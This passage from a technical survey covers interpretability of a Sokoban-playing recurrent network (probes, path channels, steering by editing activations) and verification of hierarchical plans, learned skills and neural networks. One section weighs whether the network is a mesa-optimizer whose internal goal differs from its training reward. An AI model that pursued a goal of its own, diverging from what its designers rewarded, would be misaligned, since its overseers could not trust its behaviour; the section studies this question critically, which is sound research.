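A probe on one raw square is a weak baseline, because a single square shows little more than its own contents. The 3×3 patch is a stronger baseline, and the probes on the cell state still scored far higher. Widening the input from one square to 3×3 roughly doubled the scores on the raw board but hardly changed those on the cell state, which suggests that the network stores information about each square at that square's own position.

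The control is limited because a sufficiently powerful probe might work out much of the route from the whole board, as anyone who can solve the level can. The results show that the network has computed something that simple probes could not get from the nearby squares, but not that it uses this information.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of its coming moves. They trained probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the small ones, but they only slightly outperformed probes trained on the raw board. The plan appears to be a map of directions rather than an ordered list of moves. Someone who looked only for the list might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

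### Watching the plan form

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows after every tick to watch routes develop. The arrows usually formed connected paths between boxes and targets. Some paths grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program searches from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet.

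In one level, the arrows first showed the agent pushing a box down a passage to the nearest target. This would have blocked the way to another box, and over the next few ticks the arrows changed to a longer route. In other levels, the arrows initially led two boxes to the same target, then redirected one box to another target. Bush and colleagues interpret such changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

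The researchers designed the levels in these examples to make the plans easy to see. They also measured plan formation over 1,000 episodes with five thinking steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The decoded arrows predicted the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks.

A further test varied how far ahead the agent had to look. Each level had a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocked the corridor. The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps with the shortest corridors and three with the longest. In the plans the researchers plotted, a path grew back from the far end of the corridor, and the direction of the first push changed when it reached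 the entrance. This is stronger evidence of planning than a general improvement with extra time, because the time required grew with the distance the search had to cover.

The agent could also revise a plan while carrying it out. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the arrows changed to go round it. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in some levels and kept the longer route in others. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. The decoded route may therefore not be the best one available, even for an agent that plans.

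### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows affect behaviour by building levels with a short and a long solution. In one set of levels, the agent could take either of two paths to reach the boxes. In the other, it could push one box along either of two routes to a target. Without an intervention, the agent chose the short solution.

A probe computes the score for label $k$ with a vector of weights $w_k$. To encourage the network to represent that label at a square, the researchers added this vector to the cell state at the corresponding position:

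$$g \leftarrow g + w_k$$

They added the vector for "never" along the short route at every step. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the appropriate direction until the agent or the box had moved that way. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes.

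| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box path, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box path, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success with agent paths varied greatly between probes. Without this control, the 56.2% success rate for box paths in the first layer would look like stronger evidence than it is. In the third layer, the probes' directions worked much more often than random vectors for both kinds of path, so these directions clearly influence what the agent does.

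Adding the right directions to DRC's activations also let it solve some levels with a blockable corridor without the thinking steps it normally needs. The best layer for this depended on the concept. In the second layer, adding the direction for the agent's path into the corridor was highly effective, while adding the direction for pushing the box aside worked no better than a random vector. In the third layer, the box direction worked much better than the path direction. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans around the second layer and can still revise box routes in the third.

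Despite these success rates, an observer cannot always redirect the agent. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested ordinary hard levels, where another route may ruin the solution. They changed the activations by the smallest amount that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level. Their box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy, but these changes redirected the box in only 49.3% of cases on average, and the agent's own path in 7.1%.

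Many of the failures came from moves that would have left a box stuck, so the researchers also calculated a best-case score. It counts a success if the agent follows any of the three alternative directions without making such a move. This raised the scores to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually replaced a bad plan with a better one. Bush and colleagues had intervened at several squares and offered the agent a workable alternative, which probably explains much of the difference.

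### Reading the channels directly

A probe combines many activations, some of which may only correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked at the channels one by one instead. They found that many, which they call path channels, already work as maps of future moves. For example, a "box right" channel is highly active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

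Their DRC has 96 channels in its hidden states:

| Channels | Number | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | where the agent will push boxes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | where the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | future movement in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | mainly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
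| No label | 21 | unknown |

The first three rows make up the 59 path channels. A channel's activity can lie one or two squares away from the square it refers to, so anyone plotting the channels has to correct for this displacement. The researchers found each displacement by shifting the channel's map up to two squares in either direction and choosing the shift that best matched the agent's future moves.

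To test the classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, then let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This removes the memory of the plan without disabling the channels. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To check whether the difference was due only to the larger number of path channels, the researchers repeated the test on 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

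They then changed activations according to the labels and counted how often the agent took a different move as intended:

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, after copying across the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
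| Agent probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% show that the researchers found the last stage before the move, but those channels contain no later steps, so they are poor evidence of a plan. The path channels were only slightly better than the probe for boxes, with overlapping margins of error, but much better for the agent's path. The probe figures are the best-case scores, so a comparison with the averages would make the channels look much better than they were. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the agent channels control the move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the score for those channels includes moves when it was pushing one.

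The labels do not account for the whole network. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels did some damage, and 21 of those have no known meaning. The researchers describe the unlabelled channels as not very useful, but they might still affect the plan in some levels.

### How the weights build a route

Because individual channels have a meaning, the researchers could inspect the weights between them and see how the network constructs a plan.

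1. Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of path beside them.
2. Other kernels extend each piece by one square, forward from the boxes and the agent or backward from the targets. The kernels for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop the extension.
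4. The extension kernels also spread these negative values back along a path that has reached a dead end. This weakens the path and lets another one develop.
5. Where several short-term paths compete for the same square, the channel with the strongest activation suppresses the others.

Suppose the corridor had no door, with a box in cell 3 and a target in cell 7. The agent would have to push the box right from cells 3, 4, 5 and 6. The "box right" channel would first become active at cell 3, because of the box, and at cell 6, because of the target. One extension from each end would add cells 4 and 5 and complete the route. Extending the route only from the target would take three updates.

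Taufeeque and colleagues traced the pruning in a 20×20 level. A path growing back from the target went straight at a fork, then turned and hit a wall. Negative activation spread from the wall back towards the fork, and the path that turned at the fork replaced the blocked one. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network tried to complete its route through the wall.

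They then repeated this intervention in cases from 512 levels where part of a path had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. Making that square's activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative activation has other uses in those channels, including choosing between directions.

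In a level with two equally good routes, both were initially active, but one quickly suppressed the other, which is how the network chose between them. Removing the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels left both routes active. The box route passes into the agent channels shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it. The agent channels add the walking between pushes, and the next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square.

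### A comparison with value iteration

Both DRC and a value iteration network spread information from square to square with small kernels, so both need repeated updates to plan over a distance. At the next step, DRC can continue from the plan in its memory, whereas the VI module starts each plan from a map of zeros.

An observer can start from any cell of a good value map and follow the values to the goal, but DRC's path channels mainly mark planned routes. If something moved the agent off those routes, there might be no plan to read until the network had made a new one. The channels' activation also does not measure how good a route is. Every step in Sokoban reduces the total reward, so if the channels contained values like those in value iteration, a longer route would have lower values at its start.

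Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two partial routes into the network's memory, one with a total length of 13 squares and the other 7. Both stopped two squares short of the target. The network completed both and then chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, it chose the shorter one. The network seems to select the route that connects to the target soonest and most strongly. This usually favours short routes, because all routes normally start to grow at the same time. The test used a single level and an artificial starting state, so it is better evidence of how the selection can work than of how often the agent makes such choices.

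Activations fade along very long paths, which an observer could mistake for discounting. The researchers attribute the fading to training, which made the kernels only strong enough for small boards. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve a level enlarged to 40×40 squares, but a larger multiplier could cause a plan to get stuck in a loop. The network's final layers accept only one board size, so for these large boards the researchers had to replace them with a small probe that chose the moves.

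### Box paths, agent paths and hierarchy

The box and agent channels form two levels in one sense. The box paths specify where the boxes should go, and the agent paths add the moves that get them there. Bush and colleagues found fewer mistakes in the decoded box plans than in the agent plans, and think the agent plans mainly in terms of boxes and then fills in its own movements. An observer could summarise the box paths as "push this box to that target", which is close to a list of subtasks.

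But the network doesn't seem to work through such a list. Researchers have found no DRC channel that acts like an option by selecting one box as the current task and keeping it selected until the agent has finished. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first. This can save steps, but Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain what determines when the agent switches boxes.

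Their 2024 study tested this more directly. Probes predicted which box the agent would move next with an F1 score of 0.74 and which target it would fill next with a score of 0.54. Changing these predictions altered the agent's behaviour as intended at best 15.1% and 13.2% of the time. An observer can partly decode the next subtask, but there is little evidence that the network uses this information to direct its moves. In the sequence models, by contrast, inserting a controller for a subgoal produced a whole stretch of matching behaviour.

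Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves from about ten to 50 steps ahead. Both contain the same kind of information, a direction at a square, so they do not supply the missing level. The separation lets the network plan two visits to one square. If one box has to be pushed right through a square and another has to be pushed down through it later, "right" is active in a short-term channel and "down" in a long-term one. After the first push, "down" also becomes active in the short-term channel.

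In the corridor, a network that used the same scheme could represent "left" at cell 2 in a short-term channel and "right" there in a long-term one. The observer could then see that the agent will go left before it comes back, which the map of next visits did not show. The channels would still not show that it goes left to fetch a key. DRC's plan is therefore hierarchical in the weak sense that one kind of path guides another, but it has no known level of subtasks like those in an options-based agent or a task network.

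### Other networks and games

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in four more DRC networks that they had trained separately. An automatic method identified 28 to 36 path and next-action channels in each. These counts are approximate, because the method had an F1 score of 73.7% against hand-assigned labels when it identified the box and agent channels of the original network. All four networks had long-term and short-term channels and similar kernels for extending paths, and competition between directions was clear in most of them. The plan representation is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though all five networks had the same design and played the same game.

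Bush and colleagues also studied a network with 24 layers and no memory between steps. Its box plans became easier to decode up to about the tenth layer and its agent plans up to about the sixteenth, which fits the idea that it plans the pushes first. As in the sequence models, the layer with the most accurate probe was not always the best place to intervene. Interventions on this network worked very well in the first layer, even though probes were more accurate in later layers. In a nine-layer DRC, changing box routes worked much better in the sixth layer than in the eighth, where the probe was slightly more accurate.

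An observer can use Bush and colleagues' method with other games by choosing new concepts. For Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, they suggest probing for the bricks that the agent will remove over the next ten hits. The observer could watch whether a planned hole develops through the wall, then try to make the agent drill elsewhere. Probing one position at a time makes sense only if the network's activations keep the layout of the screen. For a robot whose network has no such layout, the observer would have to probe a whole layer. Bush and colleagues report preliminary results from Mini PacMan but leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

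Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a strong chess-playing neural network looked a few moves ahead internally, but they did not test whether it could plan more broadly.

### Is DRC a mesa-optimizer?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a learned system that pursues a goal by internal search. The idea matters for safety because the system's goal might differ from the one its designers rewarded. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues claimed that DRC proves the existence of mesa-optimizers that act as agents. Their evidence is its planning process and its path activations, which guide its choices somewhat as a value function would. They also argued that its internal goal differs from the training reward, because the activations don't account for the penalty for a longer path, but that this difference is harmless.

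The evidence for internal planning is strong. Researchers can decode routes, change them and predict many of the effects, and they have found weights that extend routes and abandon dead ends. It is less clear whether this counts as search. In 2024, several of the same researchers defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not do this, because they could not find a value for each plan. The 2025 paper did find competing routes active at the same time, but they compete square by square. The winning activation does not measure the whole route's expected reward, so DRC fits a broad definition of search better than this strict one.

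The claim that the network has a different goal is weaker still. A network that chooses the route that connects first may have a goal that ignores length, or it may have the intended goal but pursue it imperfectly. Either would explain why it chose the longer route in the researchers' test. The researchers also think that DRC estimates its future reward by counting the active squares in its path channels. If so, the network has information about path length, even though this information does not determine which route it chooses.

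The studies are not fully independent either, since all three share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso. The 2025 analysis covers one architecture and one game, and some of the network's choices remain unexplained. For instance, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can make the network switch plans. DRC is good evidence that model-free training can produce an agent that plans towards a goal. To show that the agent has a goal of its own, researchers would need to test it on levels where the suspected goal and the training reward favour different solutions, and give the network enough time to find both.

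## Checking a plan against a requirement

A requirement can apply to the plan as an observer read it, the skills that carry it out, or the behaviour of the whole agent, and whether it is met can depend on which of these is checked. Suppose each move in the corridor has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was. As written, a plan of two moves left and six right reaches the goal. An agent that made those eight moves without checking its state would succeed only if none of them failed, which has probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. An agent that chose every move from its current state would repeat any move that failed, and would reach the goal within ten moves 93% of the time.

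The kind of evidence also differs. A program can prove that a written plan follows its methods, but claims about learned skills or about plans decoded with probes usually rest on trials.

### Reaching the goal and following the methods

A plan from a task network needs two separate checks. The first is whether the actions reach the goal. A program can test this in one pass through the plan by applying the operators in order, stopping if a precondition fails, and checking the final state against the goal. The second is whether the methods can produce exactly this sequence of actions from the original task.

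With L for a step left and R for a step right, the corridor plan LLRRRRRR passes both checks. The plan LLRLRRRRRR also reaches the goal, because its two extra steps only take the agent from cell 1 to cell 2 and back. But the methods cannot produce it, since "walk to cell 7" allows only steps to the right.

Whether the detour matters depends on why the designers wrote the methods. If the methods are only meant to help the planner find a route, the detour only adds two moves. If they record a procedure that a robot must follow near people, the detour breaks the requirement even though the robot reaches the goal.

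A plan can follow the methods without achieving a task's intended effect, so the planner in *ChatHTN* adds verifier tasks. The paper proves that the planner's plans satisfy the compound tasks they started from, but only if a verifier follows every decomposition, including those from handwritten methods.

When a plan fails a check, an observer also wants to know where the fault is. *What to Do if a Plan Does Not Comply* presents a 2025 system that repairs plans by deleting and inserting actions. It handles task networks whose methods put all subtasks in a fixed order. Deleting the third and fourth moves repairs the ten-move corridor plan and shows the observer where the detour is.

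### How hard it is to find a derivation

In 1996, Erol, Hendler and Nau studied a harder question, whether a task network has any plan. This is semi-decidable in general, which means a program can find a plan if one exists, but no program can always recognise that none exists. Methods can call themselves, so a search through ever larger decomposition trees may never end.

Checking a given plan is easier because the plan's length limits how large the derivation tree has to be. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that this problem is NP-complete. A program can quickly confirm a correct derivation if given one, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

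Much of the difficulty comes from subtasks without a fixed order. Suppose a robot has to deliver several identical parcels and may mix the steps of different deliveries. The verifier receives a sequence of pickups, moves and drops, and must assign each pickup to a delivery. The number of possible assignments grows very quickly with the number of parcels.

The proof translates a known hard puzzle into plan verification. The vertex cover puzzle is to choose at most $k$ points of a graph so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. Behnke and colleagues represent each line by a compound task that must become the action for one of its two end points. The plan contains a fixed number of copies of each point's action, and other tasks account for all the copies for points that are not chosen. A derivation of the plan therefore gives a solution to the puzzle. Plan verification remains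 NP-complete even if actions have no preconditions or effects, methods impose no order and are not recursive, and the tree is only two levels deep.

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving every method a fixed order, as in the corridor. The time needed then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) also gives a polynomial result for partially ordered networks that contain only primitive tasks and have a fixed limit on how many tasks can be mutually unordered.

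The planner can also record its derivation. *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems* (Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues) notes that verification takes polynomial time when the decomposition steps are available, which is why the organisers of the 2020 International Planning Competition asked for them. The record should link each action to the task it came from, because Behnke and colleagues show that if a partially ordered plan comes with only a list of decompositions, matching its actions to the resulting tasks can still be NP-complete.

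Another option is to relax the requirement by letting the planner insert actions that no method mentions. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* explains that this makes plan existence decidable, whereas it is undecidable without insertions. Verifying a plan remains NP-complete. With insertions allowed, the ten-move corridor plan passes as the eight prescribed moves with two extra ones between them, so the relaxed requirement doesn't rule out detours.

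All these results except the 1996 one assume that a program has replaced the variables in the methods with particular objects, so that "walk to cell $d$" becomes one task for each destination. In large problems, this replacement can itself be the bottleneck. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) analyses verification with the variables left in place. This problem is EXPTIME-complete, so some cases need exponential time, and fixing the order of subtasks no longer makes it easier. If every method has at least one subtask, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough.

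The corridor's "walk" task belongs to the harder class because it has an empty method, one with no subtasks, for an agent that has already arrived. In the 2023 planning competition, 11 of the 24 totally ordered domains and 8 of the 11 partially ordered ones had no empty methods. The complexity results describe the worst case, and a verifier may still handle most practical plans quickly.

### Parsers, SAT solvers and planners

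When each method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, a task network works like the grammar of a simple language. Tasks correspond to phrases, actions to words and a plan to a sentence. A parser can therefore check a plan as it would a sentence, by finding which tasks could have produced each part of it.

For LLRRRRRR, either "walk to cell 1" or "fetch the key" can produce the first two moves, and "walk to cell 7" can produce the other six. These two parts together form "reach the goal", so the parser accepts the plan. For LLRLRRRRRR, no task can produce the eight moves after LL, and no other way of dividing the moves works, so the parser rejects the plan.

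Checking a totally ordered hierarchical plan takes at most cubic time in the plan's length, so doubling the length can make the check take up to eight times as long. *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions*, by Lin, Behnke and colleagues, extends a standard parsing algorithm, CYK, to check the methods' preconditions as well. *Using Earley Parser for Verification of Totally Ordered Hierarchical Plans*, by Pantůčková, Ondrčková and Barták, adapts Earley's parsing algorithm instead.

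For partially ordered networks, a verifier can translate the problem into a logical formula and use a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. In *Accelerating SAT-Based HTN Plan Verification by Exploiting Data Structures from HTN Planning*, Lin, Behnke and Bercher build a formula with variables for the task at each point of the decomposition tree, the method applied there, and the action in the plan that each leaf matches. The formula is true only if these choices form a valid tree whose leaves fit the plan in a permitted order.

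The verifier begins with trees of height one and raises the limit until the solver finds a solution or no taller tree could produce the plan. A simple upper limit on the height is

$$2 \times |\pi| \times (|C|+1)$$

where $|\pi|$ is the number of actions and $|C|$ the number of compound tasks. If the two walks count as separate tasks, the corridor has four compound tasks, so the limit for an eight-move plan is 80. The real tree has a height of less than ten. For a valid plan this difference hardly matters, because the verifier stops as soon as it finds a tree. To reject a plan, it has to rule out every height up to the limit.

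Höller and colleagues instead turn the verification problem into another planning problem. They replace the actions with numbered copies. The copy for position $i$ requires a fact $f_{i-1}$, deletes it and adds $f_i$. The starting state contains $f_0$, and the goal requires $f_n$, where $n$ is the plan's length. Every other action becomes impossible, so a planner can carry out only the plan under test. The new problem therefore has a solution exactly when the plan is valid. If the planner finds one, its decomposition shows how the methods produce the plan.

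In the 2022 evaluation by Höller and colleagues, this approach with a search-based planner confirmed 99.3% of 10,961 valid totally ordered plans and rejected 97.0% of 1,406 invalid ones. A parser confirmed 83.6% of the valid plans and rejected 92.5% of the invalid ones. The researchers also made a second set of problems without conditions on methods, so that they could include older verifiers that did not support them. Removing the conditions made 343 of the invalid plans valid. In the corridor example, the same change would let an agent that already had the key go and fetch it, because nothing would restrict that method to agents without a key.

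In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared their SAT verifier with the planning approach on partially ordered problems. Each run had a limit of ten minutes and 8 GB of memory.

| Verifier | Valid plans confirmed, of 1,211 | Invalid plans rejected, of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, with a tight height limit | 1,206 | 339 |
| SAT, with the simple height limit | 1,206 | 317 |
| Planning, with a SAT-based planner | 1,201 | 64 |
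| Planning, with a search-based planner | 1,115 | 300 |

Many of the invalid plans differed from valid ones by a single added, deleted or moved action. The planning approach with a SAT-based planner would be poor at finding such errors. The 64 plans it rejected all contained actions that did not exist in the problem, so preprocessing was enough to catch them. It reached no answer on the other 275. An observer should never count a plan as valid just because a verifier failed to reject it in time.

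These verifiers all check a single sequence of actions, but a partially ordered plan may allow several sequences or even simultaneous actions. Schwartz and Wolter (2026) check such a plan's order constraints directly in *HTN Plan Verification by Qualitative Temporal Reasoning*. They represent each task as an interval of time, with a parent's interval containing those of its subtasks. Their encoding is correct for derivations but does not check whether the actions can be carried out, so the observer has to check preconditions separately.

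### Chaining skills

A verified plan still depends on learned skills that may not do what their operators predict. An observer can extend the check to the skills as follows:

1. For each option, define the states from which it has to work and the states in which it may end.
2. Confirm that every state in which one option may end lies in the tested starting set of the next.
3. Find a success probability $p_i$ for each option that holds from every state in its starting set.
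4. Multiply these probabilities to get a lower limit for the whole plan.

If "fetch the key" succeeds with probability at least 0.98 and "go to the goal" with probability at least 0.95, the plan succeeds with probability at least $0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$. The options' failures don't have to be independent, because the 0.95 bound holds whichever permitted state the agent is in after fetching the key. However, the state must include everything that affects the next option.

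Suppose a robot carries out the plan, and one in ten successful pickups leaves the key loose in its gripper. If nobody has tested "go to the goal" with a loose key, the guarantee doesn't cover those runs because they fall outside the tested starting set. The guaranteed success probability is then only $0.98 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.838$. The robot may succeed more often than this, but the tests don't show that it will.

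An average success rate cannot replace a success probability that holds from every starting state. Suppose "go to the goal" always works from 19 of 20 starting states and always fails from the other, so its average success rate is 95%. If "fetch the key" succeeds 98% of the time on average but always ends in the state where "go to the goal" fails, the whole plan always fails, even though multiplying the two averages gives 0.931.

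Options learned by the option-critic are especially hard to chain in this way, because a neural termination function commonly gives every state at least a tiny probability of ending the option. Strictly, the option may then end in any state it reaches, so the next option would have to work from all of them.

Neary and colleagues built this reasoning into training in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022). Each skill has entry and exit conditions, and an upper-level model calculates how reliable each skill must be for the whole task to meet its target. If training cannot make one skill reliable enough, the model recalculates the targets for the others. For example, if the target for the corridor is 0.93 and the "fetch the key" skill has a reliability of 0.98, the other skill needs 0.949. If "fetch the key" cannot get beyond 0.95, the other skill needs 0.979.

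In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) also use a graph of subgoals to choose between routes. Each connection is a skill with length $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the skill's probability of success, so the shortest path is the one most likely to succeed. The corridor's two skills have lengths of 0.020 and 0.051, so the probability that both succeed is again $e^{-(0.020+0.051)} = 0.931$. The algorithm trains each skill from the states in which earlier skills actually end. This deals with the bad state in the last example, as long as the earlier skills don't change afterwards.

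Both methods estimate the skills' reliability from trial runs, so the trials limit how strong their guarantees can be. To claim with 95% confidence that a skill succeeds at least 98% of the time, an observer needs 149 runs without a failure. For a success rate of at least 95%, 59 such runs are enough. An observer could run these trials from every starting state in the corridor, but a robot has too many states for that, so the observer has to sample them. The result then holds only for states sampled in the same way.

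### Requirements about order and time

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements about when things happen. It uses $\Box$ for "always" and $\Diamond$ for "eventually". In the corridor, "the agent is never in the doorway without the key" becomes

$$\Box\,(\text{in cell 5} \rightarrow \text{has the key})$$

A model checker is a program that tests whether the states a system can reach satisfy such a formula. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes a tool that applies model checking to plans written by a language model. The tool expresses the user's rules in linear temporal logic and translates the plan for the model checkers PRISM and Storm. It reports any broken rules to the user and to the language model, which then tries again. An observer could check a list of options in the same way, but the check would cover the states that the plan predicts, which the options may not produce.

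Linear temporal logic can require that something happen eventually, but it can't set a numerical deadline. Signal temporal logic can, and it also defines a robustness degree, which measures by how much a run meets or misses a requirement. For a simple inequality, this is the distance from the limit. For an "always" requirement, it is the lowest robustness over the period, and for an "eventually" requirement, it is the highest.

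Suppose the corridor agent has to reach the goal within nine moves, which we write as the requirement that the cell number eventually exceed 6.5 within those moves. The eight-move plan reaches cell 7, so its robustness is 0.5. The ten-move plan has only reached cell 6 after nine moves, so it misses the deadline and its robustness is −0.5.

Li and Belta (2016), in *A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Persistent Time-Sensitive Tasks*, used robustness as the reward for training options, which gives the agent credit for near misses. They point out that an agent rewarded only for satisfying a formula gets no such credit and has to search at random until it first succeeds. Their method also builds combinations of options, such as "go to A, then B", and requires that every state in which the earlier option may end belong to the next one's initiation set.

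In their experiment, a simulated robot on a 15×15 grid had to keep visiting three regions, each at least once every 40 steps. It moved in the intended direction 70% of the time. Each region had its own option, and every option could start anywhere, so the condition for combining them always held. Training ran for 1,200 episodes of 200 option choices each and took about 36 minutes. The researchers then plotted two runs from different starting positions. Both looked as intended, although the policies had not fully converged.

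The agent's reward also depended on which combinations were available. The first set contained seven, each with its regions in one fixed order. With all 15 possible orders, the agent collected 34.8% more reward per episode, and training took about 44 minutes. More training will not help if no available combination meets the deadline.

Two successful runs are weak evidence that the agent meets the requirement. Strictly, no agent could meet it here, because moves can go wrong. There is always a small chance that the robot will miss a region for 40 steps, and in an endless run this is certain to happen eventually. An observer could instead estimate the probability that the robot completes 1,000 steps without a violation.

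Training for high average robustness is also different from training for few violations. A policy with a robustness of 2 in 90% of runs and −1 (a violation) in the rest averages 1.7. Li and Belta's reward would favour it over a policy that always achieves 1 and so never breaks the requirement.

### What a value map can guarantee

A value map supports a different kind of requirement, a limit on how much reward the agent loses by following it. Suppose no value on the map differs from the optimal value by more than $\varepsilon$, and the agent always takes the action that looks best. Let $a$ be that action and $a^*$ the optimal one. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the next state's value changes an action's value by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. If $a$ looks at least as good as $a^*$, its true value can therefore be at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ lower:

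$$Q^*(s,a) \ge V^*(s) - 2\gamma\varepsilon$$

The agent can make a similar mistake at every later step. If $L$ is the largest total loss from any state, then

$$L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most $18\varepsilon$. To guarantee that the corridor agent loses no more than 0.1, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.0056. If the map starts as all zeros, its largest error is 1, in cell 6 with the key, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by 0.9 or less. After 50 sweeps, the error is therefore at most $0.9^{50} = 0.0052$, which is small enough.

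The corridor's values are exact after nine sweeps, because the furthest starting state, cell 4 without the key, is nine moves from the goal. The general bound is looser because it also covers problems in which errors fade slowly. An observer can improve on the bound by running a tenth sweep. It leaves the values unchanged, which happens only when they are optimal, so the loss is zero.

A plan can also lose at most 0.1 in return and still fail other requirements. The ten-move plan has a return of $0.9^9 = 0.387$, which is 0.091 less than the best possible, so it passes this check even though it takes a detour that the methods forbid and misses the nine-move deadline.

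In a value iteration network, the bound applies to the latent MDP on which the network plans. Suppose this MDP treats the door as open. Exact value iteration then gives cell 3 without the key a value of 0.73, for walking straight to the goal in four moves. The bound on the loss is zero, but the real agent walks to cell 4, pushes against the door forever, and loses the whole 0.478 it could have earned.

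There is a similar bound for errors in the transitions, but it is rarely helpful. If the latent MDP sends at most a share $d$ of the probability to the wrong states, and values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the value of any fixed policy is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, d\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

In the corridor, the door alone makes $d$ equal to 1, so the limit is 9. But no policy can earn more than 1. It is more useful to compare the latent transitions with the real ones cell by cell, or to test the network's choices against the permitted moves, as Ishida and Henriques did.

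The bound may not hold inside the network. It requires every sweep to shrink errors, which is certain if the absolute values of the weights in each value kernel sum to less than 1. Training a VIN doesn't ensure this, so the observer has to add them up. In DT-VIN, the weights sum to exactly 1 by design, which makes the bound infinite. The derivation also assumes that the final layer picks the highest-valued action, so the observer has to confirm that too.

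### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification of a neural network tries to prove that its output has some property for every input in a given set, including untested ones. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for a common type of network. Their tool, Reluplex, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. By 2025, leading tools such as α,β-CROWN could handle some image networks with millions of parameters. These proofs usually cover small changes to one image, showing for instance that no slight change in brightness alters the network's answer. A small network can be harder to verify than a large one if the proof must cover a wider set of inputs.

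How hard a requirement is to check depends on whether it concerns single moves or whole runs. "Never move into a wall" concerns single moves. If a verifier proves that a network without memory meets this requirement for every map and position, the agent will meet it in runs of any length. "Reach the goal" is harder to check because the verifier has to follow the agent through many moves, or prove that some quantity, such as the remaining distance, falls with every move. Tools that follow an agent keep track of all the states it might be in, and their approximations tend to get looser with each step. In ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of such tools, most of the neural controllers have only tens to hundreds of neurons.

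A verifier can represent a VIN's planning module exactly, because the module consists of convolutions and maximum operations, but there are many of these operations. On an 8×8 map with ten sweeps, the module takes 640 maxima, each over ten channels. On a 28×28 map with 36 sweeps, it takes 28,224, and DT-VIN's 5,000 layers on a 100×100 maze take 50 million. Testing every map instead is impractical, because even with the goal in a fixed cell, an 8×8 map has $2^{63}$ possible obstacle layouts.

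DRC, the Sokoban network, is even harder to verify. It has a memory, so a proof has to cover every memory state the agent can reach. It also updates its layers nine times per move, or 450 times in a 50-move episode. These updates involve multiplications that are difficult to bound tightly.

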